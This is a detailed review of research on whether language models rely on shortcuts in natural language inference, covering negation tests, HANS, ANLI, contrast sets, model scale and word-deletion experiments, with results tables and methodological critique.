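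After further training on items with one negation in scope, DeBERTa got all such items right, but its accuracy on items with two negations in scope fell to 8.9%. It had apparently learned to reverse the answer without learning that a second negation cancels the first. Adding ScoNe's own training items raised its accuracy to 100% in every condition, even with nouns it had not seen in training. InstructGPT scored 92% to 95% when She and colleagues had it complete short stories that depended on the scope of a negation, so its failures on the NLI items are partly due to the format.

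In Tan and Blanco's tests without worked examples, Llama 3.2 scored 49.2% on ScoNe with 1 billion parameters and 53.4% with 3 billion. Both scores are close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so the small gain is almost no evidence about the effect of scale.

### Swapping in synonyms

*Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets* (Sanwal, 2024) replaced verbs, adjectives and adverbs in SNLI hypotheses with synonyms from a dictionary database. Sanwal intended the labels to stay the same. ELECTRA-small's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. Sanwal reviewed the new sentences for grammar and coherence, but that doesn't guarantee that the labels stayed the same.

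In one example, the premise describes a woman painting, and "The woman is sewing" becomes "The woman is a tailor." The model answered "neutral" and was marked wrong, although a tailor can paint. Another swap turns "talks on a cellphone" into "babbles on a cellphone", which the premise does not clearly support. *MERGE* made the same replacement in both the premise and the hypothesis, and no model lost more than 1.4 points on individual variants. Much of Sanwal's 17-point drop may therefore come from the edits. *Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details* (2024) points out that no general method ensures that an automatic edit keeps an NLI label.

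Román Jaimes used stronger checks for the premise edits. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to accept each edit, and Román Jaimes then checked the test items by hand. But GPT-5 mini had also written the edits, so the two verdicts were not fully independent.

### Negated pairs in four languages

Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) study the effect of model size most directly, in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*. They took pairs from SNLI and from FEVER-NLI, a fact-checking dataset with premises from Wikipedia, and removed the neutral ones. A program then negated the main verb of each hypothesis, so that "Quay premiered in LA" became "Quay didn't premiere in LA", or removed the negation if there was one. If the premise supports one version, it rules out the other, so every edit changes the label.

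The researchers checked all the English hypotheses by hand and corrected the program's mistakes, such as "There isn't no one running." They ended up with 6,261 pairs of hypotheses from SNLI and 2,600 from FEVER. They machine-translated the pairs into Czech, German and Ukrainian, and found no systematic errors in samples of 600 rows from each translated dataset.

They prompted nine models from three families to answer "True" or "False", without worked examples. Besides accuracy, they report how often a model gave opposite answers to the two versions, which they call sensitivity. This isn't consistency, because opposite answers can both be wrong. But consistency can be calculated from it. When the answers are opposite, the model gets either both right or both wrong, and when they are the same, it gets exactly one right. So

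share with both right = (accuracy without negation + accuracy with negation + sensitivity − 1) / 2

The English results are:

| Model | SNLI, plain | SNLI, negated | SNLI, both right | FEVER, plain | FEVER, negated | FEVER, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 91.4% | 84.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% | 76.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama 8B | 96.4% | 88.1% | 85.7% | 91.3% | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| Llama 70B | 97.2% | 92.3% | 90.9% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
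| Qwen 1.5B | 97.0% | 64.2% | 61.8% | 89.9% | 64.8% | 59.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 96.1% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 90.5% | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 96.8% | 83.2% | 80.5% | 91.5% | 89.3% | 86.7% |
| Mistral 12B | 94.8% | 89.9% | 85.9% | 91.2% | 83.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 22B | 91.3% | 69.2% | 63.6% | 90.8% | 87.5% | 84.9% |
| Mistral 123B | 95.2% | 84.6% | 80.2% | 90.8% | 89.4% | 85.8% |

Vrabcová and colleagues conclude that larger models handle negation better, and the FEVER results support this well. In all three families and all four languages, the largest model loses a smaller share of its plain-hypothesis accuracy to negation than the smallest does. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between size and the relative change in accuracy is about 0.9 in every language.

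On SNLI, the correlation is between 0.15 and 0.40, but with nine models it would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The loss still shrinks from the smallest to the largest model in nine of the twelve combinations of family and language. German Llama is one of the exceptions. Its accuracy rises from 70.0% to 85.5% on negated hypotheses and from 74.7% to 93.6% on plain ones, so the gap between the two grows.

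Comparing models within a family also doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The three Llama models come from releases 3.2, 3.1 and 3.3, and the three Mistral models are separate products. Only the Qwen models share a version number, 2.5. Most of Qwen's improvement comes between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. From 7 to 72 billion, its accuracy rises by 3.3 points on negated English SNLI hypotheses and falls by 1.6 on Ukrainian ones. The researchers also suspect that Qwen's training data included SNLI test items, because its smallest model scores 97.0% on the plain English hypotheses. If so, part of its gap comes from memorised answers.

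Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that SNLI is harder because its short captions leave out more information. Its labels may also be less reliable. If a photo shows two men, "A man is eating" and "A man isn't eating" can both be true, unless readers assume that both sentences are about the same man. FEVER hypotheses usually name their subject, which avoids this problem.

In FEVER, every model, whatever its size, gets both versions wrong in about 5% to 7% of the English pairs. Faulty labels would explain this, because the label of the negated version is derived from the original label, so one mistake makes both wrong. For this dataset, the share of pairs in which a model gives the same answer to both versions is a better measure of trouble with negation than consistency. That share falls from 26% to 5% in the Llama family and from 35% to 7% in the Qwen family.

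The researchers say their conclusion challenges that of Truong and colleagues, who tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT in 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes that earlier study as finding that larger models were as insensitive to negation as smaller ones, or more so, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. All nine models in the 2025 study had such training, so the two results may not conflict.

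The published scores also don't show what kind of mistake the models make. A model that ignores "not" and a model that answers "False" whenever it sees "not" would both do worse on negated hypotheses. The first would mostly fail whether the negated hypothesis is true or false, while the second would fail only when it is true. Separate accuracies for true and false negated hypotheses would distinguish the two.

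A model that gives the same answer to both versions may still have registered the negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and on the same prompts with the negation removed. The models preferred the right answer to the wrong one in only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts. But in 95% to 98% of pairs, adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction, often not far enough to change the answer.

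Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to later layers of the models, which favoured words associated with the prompt, such as "bird" after "fly". Stopping those layers from using earlier words raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The models were therefore processing the negation and using a shortcut at the same time. If NLI models do the same, a larger model could be more consistent either because its shortcut is weaker or because it processes negation strongly enough to outweigh an equally strong shortcut.

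## The same fine-tuned models on every kind of test

The results so far come from different models trained in different ways, so two tests may appear to give conflicting results only because the models differ. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) avoided much of this problem by running the same models on nearly all of the tests.

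They went through 177 research papers from 2020 to 2022 and listed the combinations of training and test data that researchers had used to study robustness. They then fine-tuned 19 models from five families (RoBERTa, DeBERTa-v3, GPT-2, OPT and T5), with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model three times with different random seeds, except for those too big for a single graphics processor. Each task had 51 training runs, so three models must have had only one run each, which makes the scores of the largest models the least certain.

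The models date from 2019 to 2022, so the study is good evidence about fine-tuned models of that period. It is weak evidence about the far larger systems of 2026, which people mostly prompt rather than fine-tune.

### The best score on each test

Gupta and colleagues judged performance on the harder tests only for models that scored at least 85% in-domain, because those are the ones people might deploy. The table gives the best score among these models on each test, and the difference between that score and the same model's in-domain accuracy.

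| Test | Best score | Points below in-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI-hard (matched) | 88.4% | 3.0 |
| SNLI-hard | 85.5% | 6.6 |
| Counterfactually revised SNLI | 82.9% | 9.2 |
| Negation stress test | 76.8% | 14.4 |
| Word-overlap stress test | 83.1% | not given |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.95% | −6.8 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% | 21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% | 21.9 |
| ANLI, round one | 66.0% | 26.1 |
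| ANLI, round three | 49.6% | 42.5 |

Each row shows whichever model did best on that test, so no single model achieved all of these scores. On HANS, three different models trained on SNLI did best: T5-11B on lexical overlap, T5-3B on subsequence and DeBERTa-v3-large on constituent. A copy of T5-11B trained on MNLI had the best MNLI-hard score.

The paper's figures for whole collections of tests are unreliable. It gives 98.9% for HANS as a whole, but the best scores on HANS's three parts average only 80%. The figures for the matched stress tests (90.6%) and the GLUE diagnostic set (95.0%) look wrong in the same way, since each equals the highest score on any single part.

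Still, the scores are well above those of earlier models. In 2020 the best of three large pretrained models scored 60.0% on the negation test and 71.0% on the word-overlap test. On MNLI's hard subset, DIIN scored 64.1% in 2018. The gap between easy and hard items is larger than it appears in the table, because the in-domain test set includes the hard items. If hard items make up 46% of MNLI and 33% of SNLI, the best models score about 94% and 95% on the easy items. Their gaps are then roughly 6 points on MNLI and 10 on SNLI, compared with 24 and 21 for DIIN.

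The HANS results are less encouraging. Half of the items are entailments, so a model that gets all of those right and scores 70.3% on the subsequence part is right on only 41% of the non-entailed items. The same calculation for lexical overlap gives 98%. The best models had almost stopped wrongly labelling hypotheses as entailed when they reshuffled the premise's words, but still often did so when the hypothesis was an unbroken piece of the premise.

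### One model, many verdicts

The paper's appendix lists, for each test, the model whose accuracy dropped least from its in-domain score. This measure can favour weak models. Among models trained on MNLI, the one listed for HANS subsequence items is OPT-125M, the smallest OPT model. It scored only 56.1% on those items, where guessing would give 50%, but its drop was the smallest because it had scored only 74.4% on MNLI.

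T5-11B trained on SNLI had the smallest drop on eight tests, enough to compare its performance on different kinds of item. For the other tests, the smallest drop gives an upper limit on its score. On HANS subsequence items, for example, T5-3B had the smallest drop, 21.9 points. T5-11B dropped at least that much from its 92.1%, so it scored at most 70.2%.

| Test | T5-11B trained on SNLI | What the score alone would suggest |
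|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 92.1% | It has nearly mastered the task |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.95% | It has given up the word-overlap shortcut |
| HANS, constituent | At most 71.1% | It still uses a word-overlap shortcut |
| HANS, subsequence | At most 70.2% | It still uses a word-overlap shortcut |
| Stress tests overall | 89.1% | Added phrases and typing errors hardly matter |
| GLUE diagnostic, conjunction | 82.5% | It handles "and" fairly well |
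| GLUE diagnostic, negation | 74.4% | It understands negation but makes many mistakes |
| GLUE diagnostic, intervals and numbers | 60.5% | It is poor with quantities |
| GLUE diagnostic, downward monotone | 23.3% | It does no better than guessing |

T5-11B's stress-test average of 89.1% is doubtful. By the same reasoning as for HANS, the model scored at most 88.8% on ordinary MNLI items. Most of the stress tests alter such items, and distracting phrases and spelling mistakes are unlikely to have raised its score, so the 89.1% too may be its score on the easiest part of the test.

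The GLUE diagnostic is a set of hand-written sentence pairs that accompanies GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tests. The pairs are sorted by the kind of reasoning they require. In the negation category, the label depends on a word such as "not". In the negation stress test, however, a model has to recognise that "and false is not true" makes no difference to the label. A model that ignored every negation could therefore do well on the stress test and badly on the diagnostic's negation category.

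In upward-monotone contexts, the usual inference from specific to general holds. Downward-monotone contexts reverse it, as a single negation in scope does in *ScoNe*. For example, "A woman is not selling sticks" entails "A woman is not selling bamboo sticks".

SNLI prepares a model badly for downward-monotone items. A model that learned to treat added detail as a sign of a neutral hypothesis would label the bamboo-stick pair neutral. RoBERTa failed on *ScoNe* in a similar way. The pattern isn't purely an annotation artifact, because dropping detail does preserve truth in most sentences. The model goes wrong when it applies this rule where a negation has reversed it.

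The score of 23.3% is imprecise. It fits 7 correct answers out of 30, which random guessing among three labels would produce fairly often. But none of the accurate models scored above 30% on these items, whereas the best score on upward-monotone items was 79.4%. The best score on double negation was 94.1%, perhaps because ignoring both negations still gives the right answer, as it does on *ScoNe*.

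T5 may owe some of its success to the labelled examples in its pretraining. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) avoided the default T5 models because, they write, these had already been trained on all of SNLI. The other four families had no such training, so T5-11B and OPT-13B differ in much more than size.

High accuracy on a second dataset can also be misleading. T5-11B trained on MNLI scored 90.2% on SNLI, only 1.3 points below its MNLI score, and Gupta and colleagues consider this kind of transfer largely solved. But crowd workers wrote both datasets under nearly the same instructions, so cues learned from one will often work on the other. On Dialogue NLI, which comes from conversations, every model trained on MNLI lost at least 14.8 points.

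### Items made to fool a model

ANLI, the hardest test in the table of best scores, came from a contest between people and models. *Adversarial NLI*, as the 2019 paper of that name describes it, grew over three rounds:

1. A writer received a premise and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that the current model would get wrong.
2. Other people checked the label of each hypothesis that had fooled the model.
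3. The researchers set aside a new test set, trained a stronger model on the data collected so far, and began the next round with it.

The writers could see the model's answers and adapt to them, so the later rounds contain harder and more complex items. The best score fell from 66.0% in round one to 53.5% in round two and 49.6% in round three. The reported drops imply that these scores came from models with about 92.1% in-domain accuracy, which fits T5-11B or T5-3B trained on SNLI.

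A score of 49.6% shows that these items are difficult for the model, but not why. Writers could fool a model by exploiting a shortcut, or by requiring knowledge or arithmetic that it lacked. ANLI's premises are also short passages, while SNLI's are captions, which puts models trained on SNLI at a disadvantage. The test does distinguish between models. Models of many types and sizes do well on Breaking NLI, which changes single words, and the best scores 97.9%, but none does well on ANLI's third round.

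Programs such as TextFooler can also search for edits that fool a model. TextFooler replaces important words with apparent synonyms until the model's answer changes. On MNLI, it seemed to succeed against GPT-2-XL 94.9% of the time. When Gupta and colleagues counted only the attacks that also left the correct label unchanged and escaped a detector they had trained to recognise such edits, the success rate fell to 6%.

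Part of that fall comes from bad test items. GPT-4 judged the edited items and found that three of the five attack programs had changed the correct label in about 40% of cases, on average across the 19 models. (GPT-4 agreed with a human judge on 80% to 84% of a sample.) The detector accounts for much of the rest, but the model still mislabels the edits that the detector catches. The 6% therefore describes the model and detector together, and the model's own weakness lies somewhere between the two figures.

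### Contrast sets outside NLI

For contrast sets, Gupta and colleagues used a single prompted model, Flan-T5-11B, instead of the 19 fine-tuned ones. They tested it on CondaQA and nine of the datasets from the original contrast-set study, but left out the parsing results because prompting worked poorly on that task. The experiment adds another kind of test, but it provides no evidence about the cues in SNLI and MNLI because it includes neither dataset.

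Each prompt to Flan-T5 contained an instruction and eight worked examples. The model's accuracy on the original items was much higher than its consistency, as expected, since consistency is the stricter score. It was substantially more consistent than the 2020 models on film reviews and three other datasets. On yes/no questions (BoolQ) and on DROP, which requires arithmetic over a passage, it was more accurate than the older models but not clearly more consistent.

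Asking for reasoning before the answer didn't raise consistency on any dataset. Sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer helped on only two. Flan-T5's low scores are more striking because its instruction training had included training data for every dataset except CondaQA.

On BoolQ and one other reading test, Tülu-2-13B, a model built on Llama 2, was almost as accurate as Flan-T5 but less consistent. The two models differ slightly in size but also in architecture and training, so the difference in consistency can't be attributed to scale.

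### HANS scores within a model family

The best evidence that size helps comes from HANS. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned six sizes of BERT and two sizes each of RoBERTa and ALBERT on MNLI, once with a widely used training program and once with their own. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained four of the same models for up to 20 passes through the data. The MNLI scores in the table come from the widely used program.

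| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS, common program | HANS, Bhargava and colleagues' program | HANS, Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4M | 64.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | – |
| BERT-mini | 11.3M | 72.3% | 51.0% | 52.3% | – |
| BERT-small | 29.1M | 76.5% | 50.4% | 51.1% | – |
| BERT-medium | 41.7M | 79.6% | 51.0% | 52.0% | – |
| BERT-base | 110M | 83.7% | 54.0% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
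| BERT-large | 340M | 85.9% | 72.0% | 77.8% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 87.5% | 73.1% | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 90.3% | 80.0% | 82.1% | 77.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 11M | 83.1% | 66.6% | 69.2% | – |
| ALBERT-large | 17M | 85.1% | 70.6% | 70.5% | – |

The large version beats the base version in all eight comparisons, although the difference for ALBERT is within the variation between runs. Across the four BERT models smaller than base, from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, MNLI accuracy rises by 15 points while HANS accuracy stays at chance. Someone who tested only these four would conclude that scale doesn't reduce reliance on this shortcut.

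With the common program, the gap between MNLI and HANS accuracy is 14 points for BERT-tiny, 30 for BERT-base and 14 for BERT-large. BERT-tiny is at chance on HANS and BERT-large is well above it, so their equal gaps do not mean the two models are equally robust.

Parameter counts don't predict the scores across families. ALBERT-base has about as many parameters as BERT-mini but scores 16 points higher on HANS, because ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer and so does far more computation with them. RoBERTa-base does about as well as BERT-large with roughly a third of the parameters. It has BERT-base's architecture but was trained on about ten times as much text.

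The training program matters as much as size. BERT-base scored 54.0% with one program and 69.0% with the other, while its MNLI accuracy barely changed. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that even repeated runs with similar ordinary test scores can generalize very differently. Comparing one small model with one large one could therefore rank them wrongly by chance.

### Learning from a few exceptions

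Tu and colleagues attribute these results to 727 training items in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. A model that learns from these exceptions can do well on HANS. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261 such items, presumably because they matched words differently.)

To test this, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed training items, starting with those that had the most word overlap. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models fell close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of items at random did not cause a similar drop. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others, so more capable models may need fewer of these exceptions, but all the models needed some.

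Models also learn the exceptions late. BERT-base's MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Gupta and colleagues trained every model for three passes, which may have been too few to learn the exceptions and could partly explain the models' weak results on the subsequence and constituent parts of HANS.

If this explanation is right, increasing a model's size counters the overlap shortcut only by helping the model learn from rare training items that contradict it. How much size helps should then depend on how many such items there are and how hard they are to learn from.

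Results on PAWS fit this prediction. PAWS tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, using pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" After training on ordinary question pairs, BERT-base scored 36.1% and BERT-large 40.1%. RoBERTa-base scored 42.6%, but RoBERTa-large only 39.5%, with large variation between runs. The training data contained 247 exceptions like those in PAWS.

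PAWS sentences are also longer and more complex than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 items of each kind, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, T5-11B scored only 50.8% on PAWS after training on ordinary question pairs. PAWS is not an NLI test, but it tests for almost the same overlap shortcut, and larger models have almost no advantage on it.

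A model that passes HANS may still be biased toward entailment. Bhargava and colleagues inserted random characters into some of the words in MNLI training items on which BERT-base had low confidence. Its accuracy rose by 18 points on entailments and fell by 29 on contradictions. The model may default to entailment when its confidence is low, though the inserted characters may also have obscured the words that made the contradictions clear.

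### Where the order by size breaks

Model size best predicts how models rank on ordinary accuracy and, from base size upward, on HANS. It predicts rankings less well for small groups of items, tests of specific skills and models trained in an unusual way.

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, looked for individual MNLI items on which a larger BERT does worse. The difficulty is noise. Two copies of the same BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds, give different answers on about 8% of items, even though their overall accuracies are nearly identical. To separate real declines from luck, the researchers did the following:

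1. They pretrained ten copies of BERT at each of five sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times.
2. They combined the five fine-tuned versions of each copy and calculated, for each item, the share of the ten copies that answered correctly.
3. They counted the items on which this share was at least 40 percentage points lower for BERT-large than for BERT-mini, which came to 4.2% of the total.
4. They repeated the count with two groups that each contained five small and five large copies. Any difference between these groups is due to chance, and it reached 40 points on only 0.35% of items.

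BERT-large is therefore worse than BERT-mini on at least 3.9% of the items, or roughly 380 in the development set, although its overall accuracy is 10 points higher. Some of these items have wrong or disputed labels, so BERT-large may be giving a better answer than the annotators, but others are labelled correctly. A test built only from these items would rank the smaller model first.

The result shows that a larger model can gain 10 points on average and still have real losses on some items. A diagnostic set of a few hundred examples could happen to contain many of the items with losses. The result doesn't show that larger models use more shortcuts, because Zhong and colleagues used ordinary MNLI items and did not select them for cues.

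Gupta and colleagues found more irregularities with CheckList, a method that tests one simple skill at a time. They give numerical results by model size only for duplicate-question detection, not for NLI. One of the 53 tests checks whether a model treats becoming "less hopeful" as the same as becoming "more hopeless".

| Family | Tests with a gain of 10 points or more and no notable drop | Tests with a drop of 10 points or more between sizes |
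|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 15 | 1 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 4 | 10 |
| OPT | 5 | 20 |
| T5 | 8 | 12 |

The table converts the paper's percentages to counts. The families differ partly because RoBERTa and DeBERTa come in only two sizes, while the others have at least four, which gives accuracy more chances to drop. Even so, OPT lost at least 10 points at some step up in size on 20 of 53 simple tests. Overall CheckList accuracy generally rose with size before levelling off, and two newer models with 13 billion parameters did not improve on T5-11B.

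Size can also change how a model responds to a training method. Ross and colleagues trained BART, GPT-2 and T5 models on between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI items, with and without human-written explanations of the labels. The models trained with explanations learned to give the label first and then explain it. Within each family, the larger models gained more robustness from the explanations, or lost less. Explanations made BART and GPT-2 more robust when there were few training items, but with many items they usually lowered accuracy on the hard subsets, except for BART-large.

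Two tests gave conflicting evidence about the same model, T5-large. With at least 5,000 training items, explanations narrowed its gap between easy and hard SNLI items, which suggests that it relied less on cues, but they also lowered its accuracy on HANS, which suggests that it relied on them more. Ross and colleagues defined easy and hard items by statistical associations in the training data, the strongest of which was between high word overlap and entailment. Only 76 test items counted as easy and 333 as hard, so one easy item changes accuracy on the easy subset by 1.3 points.

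## Prompted language models, deleted words and newly written items

A fine-tuned model is trained on thousands of labelled NLI pairs, from which it can learn that "not" often goes with contradiction. A prompted model is given only an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples, but it could still have learned the cue from those examples, from NLI data in its instruction training, or from ordinary text, where people often contradict a claim by negating it.

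Prompted models may also have memorized test items, because their pretraining text comes from the web and may include the benchmark and its labels. A correct answer could therefore come from inference, a cue or memory. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to distinguish these by deleting words from MNLI and ANLI items, and then from items too new for any of the models to have seen.

### Answering without the nouns

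Deleting every noun turns the bamboo-stick contradiction into roughly "A selling talking to two on a" and "A is not taking for any of her." A reader can no longer tell who is selling what, but "not" remains, so a model that links it to contradiction will still give the right label.

Retention measures how much of a model's above-chance performance survives such damage:

R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

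For example, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored 87.8% on intact MNLI items and 72.8% after the nouns were deleted. Chance is 33.3%, so it was 54.5 points above chance before the deletion and 39.5 points above it afterwards. Its retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that it kept, is 39.5 / 54.5, or 72%. High retention isn't a strength, because people find many of the damaged items difficult or impossible to label.

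Deleting words also pushes prompted models towards one answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all items before picking the highest, which raised DeepSeek's retention from 22% to 49%. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 provide no label scores, so their figures are uncorrected and may be too low.

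| Model | MNLI, intact | MNLI, retention without nouns | ANLI, intact | ANLI, retention without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
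| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds, and those for RoBERTa come from a larger version of the model trained partly on ANLI. Every system that answers directly keeps 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a model. Shuffling the words produces a similar contrast.

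The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, so they give the best comparison of model sizes. Their retention on MNLI is almost the same. On ANLI the 32B model retains slightly more than the 7B model, but nearly all of that difference comes from round two, where the 32B model retains 19% and the 7B model 3%. In round one the 32B model retains 23% and the 7B model 25%.

Prompted models also adapt less to deleted words than fine-tuned models do. Training RoBERTa on items without nouns raised its accuracy on such items from 72.8% to 77.7%. OLMo 3 32B's MNLI retention was 72% whether the five worked examples in its prompt were intact or had their nouns removed.

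### Has the model seen the benchmark?

If memory explained the high retention on MNLI, the models should be more familiar with MNLI than with ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

- They hid one content word per item and had Qwen3.8-27B guess it. When the word occurred nowhere else in the pair, the model was right for 29% of MNLI items and 27% to 34% of ANLI items, depending on the round.
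- They measured how probable a model finds the least likely words of each item, since remembered text tends to contain fewer surprises. OLMo 3 32B found the first two rounds of ANLI the most familiar, and Qwen showed no such pattern.
- They searched OLMo's public pretraining data for 13-token sequences from the items. They found text from 21% of MNLI premises and from 71% to 72% of premises in ANLI's first two rounds, which come from Wikipedia. Long hypotheses turned up in 4% of cases or fewer for both datasets.

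By these measures ANLI's text is at least as familiar as MNLI's, yet the models keep far less of their performance on it when items are damaged. They also did not keep more of their performance on items whose premises were in the pretraining data. Of 80 comparisons across models, datasets and kinds of damage, seven showed a statistically reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected to by chance.

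Madaan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They trained two Llama-style models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so that they knew what was in the training data. They marked test items as contaminated based on how much of each item's text also appeared in that data. Leaving those items out hardly changed the scores on any of their NLI benchmarks.

Both checks mostly detect premises, which come from public sources. A model that has read a premise hasn't necessarily seen the hypothesis or the label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found too few hypotheses, 10 to 18 per task, to test hypotheses separately. Their search covered the training data of OLMo 2 rather than OLMo 3 and would miss a paraphrased copy. No training data was available to search for the hosted models, which run on a provider's servers.

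### Which items survive

If the cue explanation is right, damage that leaves the cues in place should reduce accuracy less on items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right than on the others. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used such a classifier, which was 54.3% accurate, to split MNLI into easy and hard items. The table shows how many fewer points the OLMo models lost on easy items than on hard ones.

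| Damage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns deleted | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Words shuffled | 6.7 | 10.2 |
| Premise deleted | 17.0 | 18.1 |

Qwen3.8-27B shows the same pattern, though its difference without nouns is smaller, at 2.0 points. In the OLMo pair, the larger model gains at least as much from the cues as the smaller one, and its retention with the premise deleted is higher, at 39% against 32%. So these results don't suggest that growing from 7 to 32 billion parameters made the model less able to exploit cues.

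However, this only shows what a model can do without a premise, when it has to guess. Guessing "contradiction" from "not" is then sensible, but the same model may ignore "not" when the full premise settles the answer. On intact items, OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on the easy ones and 87.4% on the hard ones. This gap of about 6 points could come from cues, difficulty or doubtful labels.

When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, the advantage reversed, and easy items lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones. This deletion removes "not", "no" and "never", so the result fits the cue explanation. But it also removes meaning, so the bamboo-stick hypothesis becomes "woman is taking money sticks", which looks like an entailment. Even a model that used no shortcut would make more mistakes on items like this, which are probably more common among the easy ones. The advantage without nouns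 is therefore better evidence of cue use than the reversal.

The hosted models don't show the pattern on MNLI. When the nouns were missing, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a reliable advantage on easy items only when the premise was missing, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 had none in any condition. These models were tested on smaller samples (400 items for Grok and 2,000 for the others), which makes small differences harder to detect but doesn't explain GPT-4o's result. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis don't settle why the hosted models differ. The models may have memorized MNLI items, or may use cues that a simple classifier of words and word pairs misses, such as overlap between the sentences.

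Models can also do well without the premise because they already know the answer, so high retention alone isn't enough to show that they use a shortcut. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions, a question-only classifier did no better than always giving the more common answer, so there were no obvious cues. But the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance with all the evidence deleted, probably because they knew the answers. Something similar may happen on ANLI, where GPT-4o keeps 37% without the premise, compared with 26% on MNLI.

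### Items written after September 2026

To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and dropped any sentence that overlapped with OLMo's pretraining data. Two language models not among those tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, then wrote one hypothesis per label in two styles. For the MNLI style, the models were given MNLI's instructions and examples. For the cue-free style, the instructions prohibited the best-known cues, including negation in contradictions.

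Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if every label it received matched the intended one and nobody had flagged a problem. That left 168 items in MNLI style and 148 without cues, plus 52 pairs made from two versions of a Wikipedia article.

The two styles differ as intended. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free ones. Negation words appear in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones.

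| Model | Intact, MNLI style | Intact, cue-free | Retention without nouns, MNLI style | Retention without nouns, cue-free | Retention with only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Retention with only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2% | 94.6% | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 97.3% | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
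| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8% | 98.0% | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 94.6% | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% | 96.6% | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2% | 93.2% | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2% | 93.9% | 50% | 42% | – | – |

The models don't need MNLI's familiar cues to score well. In the intact cue-free column, they score 93% to 98%, at most 5 points below their scores on the MNLI-style items.

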